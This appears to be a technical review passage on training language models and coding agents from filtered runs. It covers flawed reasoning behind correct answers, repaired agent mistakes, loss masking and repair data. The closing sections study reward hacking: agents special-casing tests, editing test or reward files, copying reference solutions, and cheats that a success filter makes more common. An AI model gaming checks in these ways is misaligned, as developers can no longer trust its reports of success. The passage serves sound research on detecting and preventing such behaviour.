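Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, counted the flawed positives that models produce without any interference. They collected correct solutions to a set of maths training problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-1.7B, and used Qwen3-32B to look for invalid steps. They found such steps in 20% to 40% of the correct solutions. Flawed positives were most common on problems that a model rarely solved.

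They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a form of GRPO that rewarded only the final answer. Its accuracy rose steadily, but flawed positives stayed at around 30% of its correct answers. Since the model was getting more answers right, it also produced more flawed positives per hundred attempts than before. By that measure, training reinforced them, though it reinforced sound solutions in the same proportion.

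In another trial, Ding and colleagues gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but reached higher accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition exam. They conclude that flawed positives help early in training and hinder it later. A weak model has few sound solutions to learn from, and flawed solutions at least lead to the right answer. Once the model can solve a problem properly, giving flawed and sound solutions the same reward doesn't train it to favour the sound ones.

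FAPO automatically switches from reinforcing flawed solutions, which reach the correct answer but contain wrong steps, to discouraging them once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. A sound solution gets a reward of 1, a flawed one gets 0 and a wrong answer gets −1. If eight attempts at a problem produce two sound solutions, one flawed one and five wrong answers, GRPO's baseline, the average reward, is $(2-5)/8=-0.375$. The flawed solution is above average, so it becomes more likely. If the model later produces five sound solutions, one flawed one and two wrong answers, the average is +0.375 and the flawed solution becomes less likely.

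Running Qwen3-32B on every solution would have been too slow, so they used its judgements to train a 4-billion-parameter model to find the first wrong step. On a test set, this detector caught 91% of flawed positives, and 87.5% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. It added less than 20% to the training time. The table shows the results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with and without the penalty.

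| Test | Accuracy, ordinary rewards | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share of correct answers, ordinary rewards | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Accuracy on a set of programming problems also rose, from 28.6% to 33.6%. The shares of flawed solutions are less certain, because Qwen3-32B both judged the results and provided the detector's training labels. The trained model may have learned to avoid what Qwen3-32B marks as flawed. Ding and colleagues also checked 60 correct solutions from each model by hand and found 15 flawed ones with ordinary rewards and 9 with FAPO. This difference is in the same direction, but the sample is small.

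The high share on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, is probably due to its multiple-choice format. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, while a guess at a number is almost never right. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) makes this point about training data and recommends adding more wrong options and making them more plausible, so that bad reasoning leads to a wrong answer more often.

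In a test with the 7-billion-parameter model, FAPO raised the score from 32.1 to 36.8. A version with a harsher penalty, which began discouraging flawed positives once there was one sound solution for every two wrong answers, raised it to 39.6. A reward based on the proportion of correct steps before the first error worked less well. With that reward, the model learned to write down only the steps it was confident about and skip the rest.

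FAPO is reinforcement learning, which also learns from failed attempts and keeps collecting new ones, so its training curves may not apply to cloning. The initial count does apply, because a success filter would have kept all of those correct solutions. A developer who cloned them would train on a set in which 20% to 40% of the examples contain a wrong step. GRPO also resembles cloning in that it gives all correct solutions to a problem the same credit. The finding about timing suggests that stricter filtering has a drawback. Flawed positives are most common on hard problems, so discarding all of them would remove many of the few successes on those problems.

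### Right answers reached by guessing

A judge model can miss a guess if every step before it is valid. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, used a test that needs no judge. They cut off the last tenth of the reasoning in solutions by two 30-billion-parameter reasoning models, one from Nvidia's Nemotron family and one from Qwen, and had the model finish it again. If the first 90% had already determined the answer, nearly all the new endings should be right.

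For short, correct solutions to hard problems, only 74% of the new endings were right on average. The new endings were more reliable when the original solution was longer. Many solutions with wrong answers had also been on the right track, and their new endings were often correct.

The model had a 74% chance of success when it reached the cut, and its choices in the last tenth added the other 26 points. The steps in the first 90% deserve some credit, because a 74% chance is a clear improvement on a problem that the model usually fails. Qian and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe those steps as low-quality text that training should not reward. The test does show that the outcome label gives too much credit, especially to short solutions. Developers who reward short correct answers to save computing costs are therefore favouring the answers most likely to be partly due to luck.

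Qian and colleagues replaced each solution's outcome label with the average result of eight new endings, which roughly doubled the computation needed for sampling. Trained this way, the Nemotron model scored 95.4% on AIME 2026, compared with 91.5% for GRPO and 89.6% before training. The Qwen model scored 90.0%, compared with 89.0% for GRPO. On one of two programming tests, Nemotron did no better than with GRPO. Giving guesses less credit explains only part of the gain, because the method also replaced some wrong endings with correct ones.

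Where the reasoning is cut also matters. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the reasoning or less, training made the model worse, because the new endings mainly reflected how hard the problem was. When they kept 99%, the text often already contained the answer, and the score on AIME 2026 was only 90.6%.

### When outcome rewards improve the reasoning

Flawed reasoning usually leads to the right answer less often than sound reasoning does, so checking only the answer still gives some evidence of whether the reasoning was sound. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved a related theorem about GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. If sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to produce a right answer, and the model makes enough attempts per problem, GRPO on average gives sound reasoning a positive advantage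 and flawed reasoning a negative one.

The update formula for exact copying leads to the same conclusion if we treat the whole chain of reasoning as one action. With $p=0.3$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.3$, one round of copying raises the chance of sound reasoning from 30% to 56%, because sound reasoning accounts for 0.27 of the 0.48 chance of a right answer.

This may seem to conflict with the constant 30% that Ding and colleagues observed, but they measured the flawed share of correct answers, not of all attempts. That share depends on whether the model can also learn which guesses are right. If it can, every answer after one round is correct and the flawed share does not change. If its guesses remain as risky as before, the share falls quickly:

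| Rounds of copying | Flawed share if the model learns the right guesses | Flawed share if guesses stay risky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 44% |
| 1 | 44% | 21% |
| 2 | 44% | 8% |

A model that trains repeatedly on the same problems can memorise their answers, which puts it closer to the middle column. Training on a constant supply of new problems should put a model closer to the right-hand column.

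Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 17,000 problems and had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model check the reasoning. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the start of training and kept rising slowly. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those solutions were still flawed.

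They also tested whether the improvement carried over to new problems by comparing the original Qwen model with a publicly available version trained on outcomes. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts at every problem in AIME 2024 and 2025. When a correct answer was enough, the original model caught up as the number of attempts grew. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts. The difference was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and there was no difference on a set that included many physics questions.

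The theorem assumes that sound reasoning succeeds more often, and Wen and colleagues accept that this assumption can fail. If a model has learned a false rule that happens to give the right answers to some problems, outcome rewards strengthen the rule. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes problems of this kind. The model sometimes answered them correctly, but a judge model rated the reasoning behind those answers as poor, and it did not improve during training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that outcome rewards improve a model's answers without changing how it internally represents arithmetic errors.

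Even persistent errors in the success check do not always make mistakes more common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained small programming models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) with tests that some wrong programs could pass. Over 400 steps of GRPO, the models improved while the amount of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat. Larger models, or the same models trained for longer, might have learned to exploit the gaps in the tests.

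### Training on solutions with wrong answers

Chandra and colleagues found that solutions ending in a wrong answer can still be useful for training, which suggests that a few wrong steps don't necessarily ruin an example. They sampled 64 solutions per problem from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and built one training set from solutions with correct answers and another from solutions with wrong ones. They then fine-tuned smaller models on each set, and on solutions written by people.

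| Model and test | Human-written solutions | Gemma, wrong answers | Gemma, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemma 2B, MATH-500 | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Llama 8B, programming | 40% | 43% | 49% |

Wrong solutions by Gemma were better training data than correct solutions by people in all four comparisons. Chandra and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that text by a similar model is easier for the student to learn from. When they had Gemma reword the human solutions without changing their content, a 9-billion-parameter student's score on MATH-500 rose from 30% to 37%. The second is that solutions with wrong answers often consist mostly of good steps. In a check of ten Gemma solutions with wrong answers and ten with correct answers, six of the wrong ones had only minor problems and four of the correct ones were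 fundamentally flawed.

The comparison with human solutions changes both the author and the correctness, so it is weak evidence about the effect of correctness alone. The last two columns compare solutions by the same author. Correct answers clearly helped on MATH-500 and programming but made almost no difference on GSM8K. They helped most in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Students scored 34% to 38% after training on correct solutions and 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones.

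Chandra and colleagues also measured how many bad examples a model can tolerate. They had Gemma write solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas, all ending in wrong answers, and mixed these with its correct solutions. The table shows the 2-billion-parameter model's best score on MATH-500. Before training, the model scored 12% when shown no worked examples.

| Completely flawed solutions in the training set | Accuracy |
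|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

A training set with 25% bad solutions still improved the model, but about half as much as a clean set. Correct answers with some wrong steps probably do less damage than these bad solutions, because most of their steps may be sound. Chandra and colleagues cite work by Havrilla and Iyer, which found that models tolerate many isolated errors but are sensitive to errors that spoil all the later steps.

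Filtering by answer can also remove useful examples. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on about 1,000 solutions with training on only the 421 that had correct answers, and concluded that the wrong ones still taught useful habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking intermediate results. The filter had mostly removed long solutions to hard problems, and the model trained on the remaining 421 was worse at adjusting the length of its reasoning to a problem's difficulty. But the result depends on the task. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning about reading-comprehension questions and tested it for social bias. Training only on correct solutions worked best, the unfiltered set came second, and wrong solutions alone did much worse.

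Wrong reasoning may even help a model that only reads it. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) put a smaller model's failed solution to a different problem into each prompt during GRPO training. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 72.0%, compared with 70.8% without the drafts. Training never rewarded the model for reproducing the drafts, so this result is not evidence that copying them would be harmless.

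*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of copying wrong steps that end in right answers. It trained models to answer questions using either correct or incorrect steps, with the same format and the same correct final answers. The models trained on incorrect steps gave the best final answers on one dataset and about equally good ones on two others. But the steps they wrote were less accurate, and were often wrong on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions. The models probably learned the format of the steps and ignored their content, so their answers did not depend on the steps. A developer who compared only the final answers would have had no reason to reject the models trained on incorrect steps.

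## Recoverable mistakes in the runs of tool-using agents

An agent that uses tools gets a response after every action, such as an error message, a failed test or a page showing the wrong date. So it can notice many of its mistakes and repair them before the run ends. This makes the agent more reliable but also makes the mistakes harder to filter out, because a mistake that the agent usually repairs has little effect on whether the run succeeds.

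### How repair hides a mistake

Suppose a coding agent edits the wrong file in 30% of its runs. It notices and undoes the edit 95% of the time, and then does as well as if it had never made the mistake. If runs without the mistake succeed 60% of the time, runs with it succeed 57% of the time. Out of 1,000 runs, the success filter keeps 420 without the mistake and 171 with it, so the share of runs with the mistake falls only from 30% to 28.9%. Chance typically moves that share by about two percentage points in a sample of this size, so the mistake could easily appear in more than 30% of the filtered runs.

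Each round of exact copying multiplies the odds of making the mistake by 0.95. The number of rounds needed to bring it from 30% of choices down to 3% is therefore

$$k=\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{0.03/0.97}{0.30/0.70}\right)}{\log 0.95}\approx 51$$

The same formula gives the number of rounds for other repair rates:

| How often the agent repairs the mistake | Rounds to fall from 30% to 3% |
|---|---|
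| 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 12 |
| 90% | 25 |
| 95% | 51 |
| 99% | 262 |
| 100% | Never |

An action that only wastes a step, such as opening the baggage rules in the booking example, belongs in the last row, unless the agent has a step limit and sometimes fails because it wasted too many steps.

Even the estimate of 51 rounds is optimistic, because it assumes the repair rate stays at 95%. As with the wrong date in the booking example, exact copying also makes the agent better at repairs. If the environment is predictable, the repair rate reaches 100% after one round, and the mistake rate then stays at 28.9%. In Russo's terms, the choice of file has very little action-influence.

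Long runs contain more of these mistakes. If an agent takes a harmful step 4% of the time, a run of 50 steps contains two on average, and only about 13% of such runs contain none. If the agent repairs each one 95% of the time, a run with two mistakes still succeeds about 90% as often as a flawless one. A developer who kept only flawless runs would discard most of the successes.

### Bad steps in successful coding runs

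A blog post about *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a method from the software company JetBrains, goes step by step through a successful run in which an agent fixed a bug. In its third step the agent opened an unrelated file, which the researchers labelled unnecessary. In the fourth it started editing the code before reproducing the bug, contrary to its instructions, and they labelled this a mistake. In the fifth it wrote a test script with one wrong line, which it corrected in the seventh. The researchers labelled the seventh step a recovery but did not count the fifth as a mistake, because the rest of the script was fine. Another judge could reasonably have decided differently, so the number of bad steps found in a run depends on who labels them.

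*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* used Claude 4 Sonnet to label every step in 5,000 successful coding runs, without showing it how the runs ended. The model marked 4.1% of the steps as harmful. In a check against 444 steps that the researchers had labelled by hand, it found only 28% of the harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it marked as harmful were not harmful. The true share in successful runs could therefore be well above or below 4.1%. The model was even worse at identifying unnecessary steps, so its labels are of little use for measuring waste.

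In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) judged whole runs instead of steps, using fixed rules instead of a language model. They took 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. For each task, they merged several passing runs into a map of known ways to solve it, and they scored each run against a map built from the other runs. To score high, an agent had to cover the important steps and explore, edit and test in a sensible order. By this measure, 20.2% of the passing runs were ideal, 69.1% were solid but imperfect, and 10.7% were "lucky passes".

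About a third of the lucky passes reached a working fix through repeated, poorly directed attempts. Another third were incomplete fixes that the tests failed to catch. But 12% were valid solutions that the rules penalised only for differing from the usual ones. The rules also miss some waste, because they don't count an action as wasteful if it also appears in the reference runs. A wasteful action that most models take would therefore go uncounted.

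The rate of lucky passes varied from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1, so what a student model copies depends heavily on the choice of teacher. A developer who chose a teacher by success rate alone would not see this difference. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the tests in 77% of its runs, the third-highest rate of the eight models, but 18.7% of its passes were lucky, many of them short runs in which it never tested its fix.

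Wasted steps are easier to count when the log records them exactly. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) examined passing runs by two teacher models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and GLM-5. Of the models' file views, 7% to 9% repeated something they had already viewed in the same run. In 8% to 9% of the passing runs, the agent used all 100 allowed steps without declaring that it had finished, but its code still passed the tests.

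For web and household agents, the evidence consists mostly of examples, such as GPT-3.5 mistakenly clicking on a table lamp in Lan and colleagues' shopping task.

### What the filter does remove

Failed runs contain more bad steps than successful ones, so filtering helps. The model that marked 4.1% of steps as harmful in successful runs marked 7.1% in 5,000 failed ones. Successes made up 39% of the full collection, so by this count the filter lowers the share of harmful steps from about 5.9% to 4.1%. Sahoo and colleagues found that failing runs were also more wasteful. These runs were 58% more likely to include files that no known solution needed, and repeated cycles of the same actions were 32% more common in them.

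The filter works better on mistakes that agents do not notice. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) looked for cases in which an agent's action did not match its stated plan, for example when it meant to run the tests for a bug but ran unrelated ones. The agent may then see the tests pass and wrongly conclude that it has fixed the bug. Of 40 runs by RepairAgent, 13 contained such a mismatch, but only one of the 10 successful runs did. Keeping only the successful runs would therefore cut the share with a mismatch from about a third to a tenth.

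*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* also gives a much higher rate of mistakes, up to 24% of steps, but this comes from 20 failed runs that the researchers labelled by hand, so it is not an estimate for successful runs. They used it to argue that failed runs are worth keeping, since at least three quarters of their steps are useful or harmless.

### Whether trained models repeat the waste

Bad steps in the training data matter only if the trained model repeats them. *From Patches to Trajectories* tested this with two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, one trained on ordinary passing runs and the other on runs that the researchers had made shorter and less repetitive. In the shorter runs, 4.7% of file views were repeats, compared with 6.7% in ordinary passing runs for the same tasks.

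The difference carried over to new tasks. On the problems each model solved, the one trained on cleaner runs took 10.3% fewer steps and made 19.5% fewer repeated file views. It also solved more problems, presumably including harder ones, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain its shorter runs.

This is good evidence that the trained model copies wasteful steps. It does not show that training made them more common, because the comparison does not include the model's behaviour before training. The two training sets also differed in other ways, since the cleaner one included tasks that the teacher could not normally solve.

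The wasted steps may also have lowered accuracy. To produce the cleaner runs, the researchers generated several possible continuations at each stage and kept the shortest of those that made enough progress. When they instead chose randomly among equally effective continuations, the training runs had 7% more steps, and the trained model solved 48.8% of the SWE-bench Verified problems rather than 50.4%. With one attempt per problem, a 1.6-point difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the extra steps helped.

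### The dilemma of the repaired mistake

A developer who knows where the mistakes are could discard every run that contains one, but those are the only runs that show how to recover.

Suppose the developer in the booking example discards the 100 successful runs that corrected a wrong date and trains on the other 600. Suppose also that this lowers the rate of wrong dates from 25% to 5% but leaves the repair rate at 50%. Then 2.5% of bookings fail because of the date. An agent that exactly copies all 700 runs enters a wrong date more often, in 14% of bookings, but it corrects every one, so no bookings fail for this reason.

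In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps to train agents on examples of repair. In their method, STeP, they first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on half of a collection of expert runs from WebShop, the household simulation ALFWorld and the science-experiment simulation SciWorld. The model then attempted the tasks from the other half while a 110-billion-parameter Qwen model checked its actions. Whenever the larger model flagged an action as wrong, it explained the error in the first person, as if the agent had noticed it, and supplied the next action. This produced 708 successful runs that contained both mistakes and repairs.

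Chen and colleagues added these repairs to the first half of the expert runs and trained the original Llama model again. Its average score rose from 0.624 to 0.672, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the other half of the expert runs instead, which contained more examples but no repairs, raised the score only to 0.636. But the repairs came from a much stronger model, so part of the gain may come from better actions in general and not from learning to recover.

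### Masking the mistake

Loss masking offers a way to keep the repair without training on the mistake. The developer gives each action a weight $w_t$, which is 0 for a marked mistake and 1 otherwise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{\tau\in D}\sum_{t=1}^{T_\tau} w_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The mistake remains part of every later situation in the run, so the model still learns what to do after making it.

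In principle, even a poor judge of single steps can remove a repaired mistake much faster than a success filter can. Suppose a judge catches only 28% of the edits to the wrong file and never marks a correct edit as a mistake. Each round then multiplies the odds of the mistake by 0.95 × 0.72 instead of 0.95, and the mistake's rate falls from 30% to 3% in seven rounds instead of 51. A real judge also marks some good steps as mistakes, which reduces this advantage or, if it marks good steps more often than bad ones, reverses it.

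The easiest way to identify mistaken actions is to use feedback from the environment. *SWE-Lego* (2026) searches the log for error messages and masks the actions that caused them, such as calls to functions that do not exist. It ignores errors that appear when the agent reproduces a bug or runs tests, since those are part of the task. The paper reports a gain of over two percentage points on coding problems. *From Patches to Trajectories* tested the same technique with two student models, two teachers and two sets of problems, and found gains of between zero and one point. Masking also left the cost of running the model almost unchanged. The method leaves wasteful or misguided actions in the training data if they do not cause an error message.

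Small gains like these are hard to measure. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 78 coding-agent set-ups with three random seeds each. A single set-up's scores typically had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and Shen and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a one-point improvement would take about 15 seeds.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* uses Claude 4 Sonnet's labels to mask harmful steps, mainly to make failed runs usable. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on runs by a stronger model and tested each version seven times on SWE-bench Verified.

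| Training runs | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed, mistakes masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, mistakes masked in the failed runs | 32.2% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, mistakes masked in both | 29.4% |

Masking raised the score by about one point when the model trained on failed runs alone, and by 3.7 points when it trained on both failed and successful runs. The masked model trained on both scored 1.3 points higher than one trained only on successes (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), but it also had twice as many runs.

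Only the last row bears on mistakes in successful runs, and masking seems to have done harm there. When the researchers also masked the steps marked as harmful in successful runs, the score fell from 32.2% to 29.4%. Chance may explain part of the drop, since models trained with different seeds differed by about one point on average. False alarms are another likely reason. Successful runs contain fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of the steps the judge marks in them are probably fine, and masking those steps removes good examples from the best part of the data.

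Chen and colleagues also masked the mistakes in their repair runs. The table compares the resulting scores with those of the same model trained without masking, and without the repair runs.

| Test | No repair runs | Repair runs, unmasked | Repair runs, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.555 | 0.595 | 0.618 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 0.702 | 0.816 | 0.716 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 0.667 | 0.719 | 0.719 |
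| SciWorld, familiar tasks | 0.656 | 0.620 | 0.664 |
| SciWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 0.541 | 0.576 | 0.660 |
| Average | 0.624 | 0.665 | 0.672 |

Most of the average gain came from adding the repair runs, and masking contributed only 0.007. Masking raised the score substantially on unfamiliar science tasks but lowered it by 0.1 on familiar household tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the household tasks are more forgiving, so a model that has also learned some wrong actions explores more widely and finds the solution anyway. There were only 140 familiar household tasks, so the drop amounts to 14 tasks, and some of it may be chance.

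Masking had a much larger effect in Li and colleagues' experiment with relabelled household runs, which contained many irrelevant actions. It seems to matter less when most steps in a run are good.

### Replacing the mistake

A developer can also rewrite the run to remove the mistake. *CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) does this for models that solve maths and science problems by writing Python code. It trains them by reinforcement learning with a reward that depends only on the final answer, so failed code and its correction get the same credit, as they do in cloning.

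Their procedure starts when a piece of code fails to run:

1. The model reads the error message and tries again, up to three times.
2. If a new version runs, a program measures how similar it is to the failed one.
3. If the two are similar, the failure was probably a slip, such as a typing error. The program puts the corrected code in place of the failed code and keeps the model's original reasoning.
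4. If they differ a lot, the original reasoning was probably wrong too. The program removes the whole failed attempt and keeps the reasoning that the model wrote for the correction.
5. The model's probability of writing the corrected code is recalculated without the error message in view, since that is the situation it will face.

The model then trains on a run in which it appears to have written working code the first time. The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after 250 training steps.

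| Test | Ordinary training | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 66.7% | 72.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 59.4% | 67.1% |
| GPQA | 56.9% | 60.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 26.6% | 26.8% |

These figures overstate what the model learned, because the program was still replacing failed code during the test. Without replacement during the test, the model scored 72.1% on AIME 2024 and 64.6% on AIME 2025. Ordinary training also did better at a lower learning rate, reaching 66.9% and 63.3%. The gain over ordinary training is therefore about five points on AIME 2024 and one on AIME 2025. Failed code became much rarer during training, so replacement reduces the model's habit of writing it even where accuracy improves little.

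Replacement removes the examples of agents repairing their mistakes. For a weaker 7-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues therefore applied it to only 70% of the runs and left the other 30% unchanged, so that the model would keep its ability to debug.

Replacing a mistake with its correction can also train the model to guess, because the correction may depend on something the agent learned from the mistake. Suppose the agent's code refers to a column named "price", and the error message shows that the column is called "unit_cost". If the corrected code replaces the original, the model learns to write a column name that it had no way of knowing.

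*From Patches to Trajectories* shows that this kind of problem can be serious. To produce cleaner runs, the researchers used a model that knew which facts the human programmer's fix depended on and could rewrite single steps to steer the agent towards them. A separate check rejected any rewritten step that mentioned files or functions the agent had not yet seen, or that drew conclusions the agent could not yet support. When the researchers removed this check, the trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 50.4% to 43.2%.

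Xu and colleagues also tried using the failed code as a negative example. They paired each failure with its correction and trained the model to prefer the correction, applying this training only to the code, not to the reasoning before it. The model became slightly better at repairing code but no better at solving problems, and training eventually collapsed. They concluded that the failures often began in the reasoning, so penalising the code alone made the model's actions inconsistent with its plans. Masking a single action has a similar weakness. If the agent edits the wrong file because it misread the bug report five steps earlier, masking the edit still leaves the misreading in the training data.

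### Labelling the whole run

An older approach keeps every step and tells the model whether the run succeeded. In *negative-aware training*, a method from 2024, the developer trains on successful and failed runs but starts each kind with a different prompt, such as a request for a correct or an incorrect solution. When people use the trained model, it always gets the prompt for successful runs.

The original tests used maths problems and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With 2,000 successful runs, the model averaged 55.9%. Adding 10,000 failed runs without labels raised this to 63.4%, and labelling them raised it to 64.6%, so most of the gain came from having more data. The wording of the labels made little difference, and two meaningless strings worked as well as "correct" and "incorrect". The failed runs came from GPT-3.5. When the researchers used failed runs from a weaker model instead,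 the average was lower than with successful runs alone.

The method has not done as well on longer tasks. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on shopping, household and science tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 0.567 with this method, 0.657 with ordinary training on expert runs and 0.670 with STeP.

Labelling whole runs as successes or failures cannot solve the problem of repaired mistakes. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a model prompted with the success label behaves exactly like one trained only on successes. A repaired mistake appears in successful runs almost as often as in failed ones, so prompting with the success label barely reduces how often the model makes it.

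### Whether coding agents need a success filter at all

If a success filter removes so few bad steps, developers might not need one. Shen and colleagues tested this at Ai2, a non-profit research institute. They had a teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, change an existing program and then describe the change. The teacher next tried to reproduce the change from the description alone. They measured success as the fraction of lines in the first change that also appeared in the second.

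Shen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on sets of up to 7,400 of these runs, filtered at four thresholds for the overlap. The strictest required every line of the original change, and the loosest accepted any run. The resulting models' average scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by at most 2.9 points, and stricter filtering did not raise them. Shen and colleagues suggest that an incorrect run can still teach useful skills, such as finding the relevant code and turning an intention into an edit.

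The experiment is too small to show that filtering has no effect. With only three seeds per threshold, the test for a difference between thresholds gave a p-value of 0.066, just short of the usual standard for significance. The overlap also measures whether the teacher repeated its earlier change, not whether that change was good. However, Shen and colleagues found that overlap with the correct fix closely tracks test results on SWE-bench.

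Their result is compatible with that of *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, where training on 5,000 successful runs produced a score 2.4 points higher than training on 5,000 failed ones. An experiment with three seeds could easily miss a difference of that size. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, even the failed runs raised the model's score from 7.0% to 28.5%, so about nine tenths of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model and one tenth from choosing its successes. The style of the runs can matter more than their outcome. When Shen and colleagues removed the teacher's written reasoning from the training data, leaving only its actions, the score fell from 41% to 23%.

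This applies only while the student has a lot to learn from the teacher. Shen and colleagues expect that filtering may become necessary once a model has mastered the skills that unfiltered runs can teach. In the *daVinci-Agency* experiment, training on unfiltered runs halved the score of an already capable model, which fits this expectation.

A model that copies all its own runs exactly, good and bad, ends up with the policy it started with, so any improvement has to come from filtering the runs. Filtering for success gives almost no information about mistakes the model can already repair.

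## Misconduct that the success check does not see

The improvement proof guarantees that exact copying will not lower the rate at which an agent passes its success check. But an agent can pass the check without doing the task as intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a coding agent can *special-case* the tests by writing a program that returns the expected answers for the test inputs but is wrong for other inputs. A success filter makes reward hacking more common, while leaving wasted steps about as common as before.

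### A cheat that passes more often than honest work

Suppose a coding agent repairs a program honestly in 90% of its runs and special-cases the tests in the other 10%.

| Action | Passes the tests (measured success) | Program works (true success) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 40% | 40% |
| Special-casing | 90% | 0% |

The developer keeps the runs that pass and trains the agent to copy them, assuming that the two pass rates stay fixed.

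| Rounds of copying | Special-casing | Measured success | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 32.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 58.0% | 25.6% |
| 5 | 86.5% | 83.2% | 5.4% |

Each round multiplies the odds of special-casing by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. A habit that has no effect on the tests, such as opening an irrelevant file, would stay at its starting rate.

More data does not help. With 20 attempts, there is a 15% chance that none of the passing runs special-cases the tests, in which case the agent may lose the habit. With 200 attempts, that chance is practically zero.

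Hard tasks make the problem worse. If an honest repair passes only 5% of the time, special-casing accounts for two thirds of the passing runs after one round. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write fast code for graphics processors, describes the same pattern in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program instead of writing its own. When it could not write correct code, these copies were probably the only answers that earned a reward. The developers switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, but it sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and used an existing library for the computationally heavy ones. They then gave zero reward to any answer that used the library's functions.

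### How many passing runs are cheats

Estimates of how often successful runs involve misconduct vary widely. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) used a judge model to check 2,300 passing runs for edits to the tests, changes to the file that records the reward, and copying from the reference solution. The judge labelled only 17 runs, or 0.7%, as reward hacking. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites a much higher figure from the software company Cursor, where an auditor model judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes on SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding problems, came from finding a known solution instead of working one out.

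Measured rates of cheating depend on how cheating is defined and on the agent's access to existing solutions. In *Marathoner*, the agents had network access while producing the training runs, and about a quarter of their attempts passed. If 0.7% of the 40,820 passing runs were cheats, the training set would contain about 300 of them, and at 63% it would contain more than 25,000. Neither rate necessarily applies to Kimi K3, the teacher model in *Marathoner*.

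### What a few copied cheats can do

Even 1% can matter if reinforcement learning follows. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could measure true success exactly. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can edit both the problem file and the test file. It can therefore pass by changing the target or by making the test always report success.

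OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 attempts, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, and about 1.2% of the kept attempts were cheats. The filter did not remove these cheats, but it barely raised their share because nearly every attempt passed.

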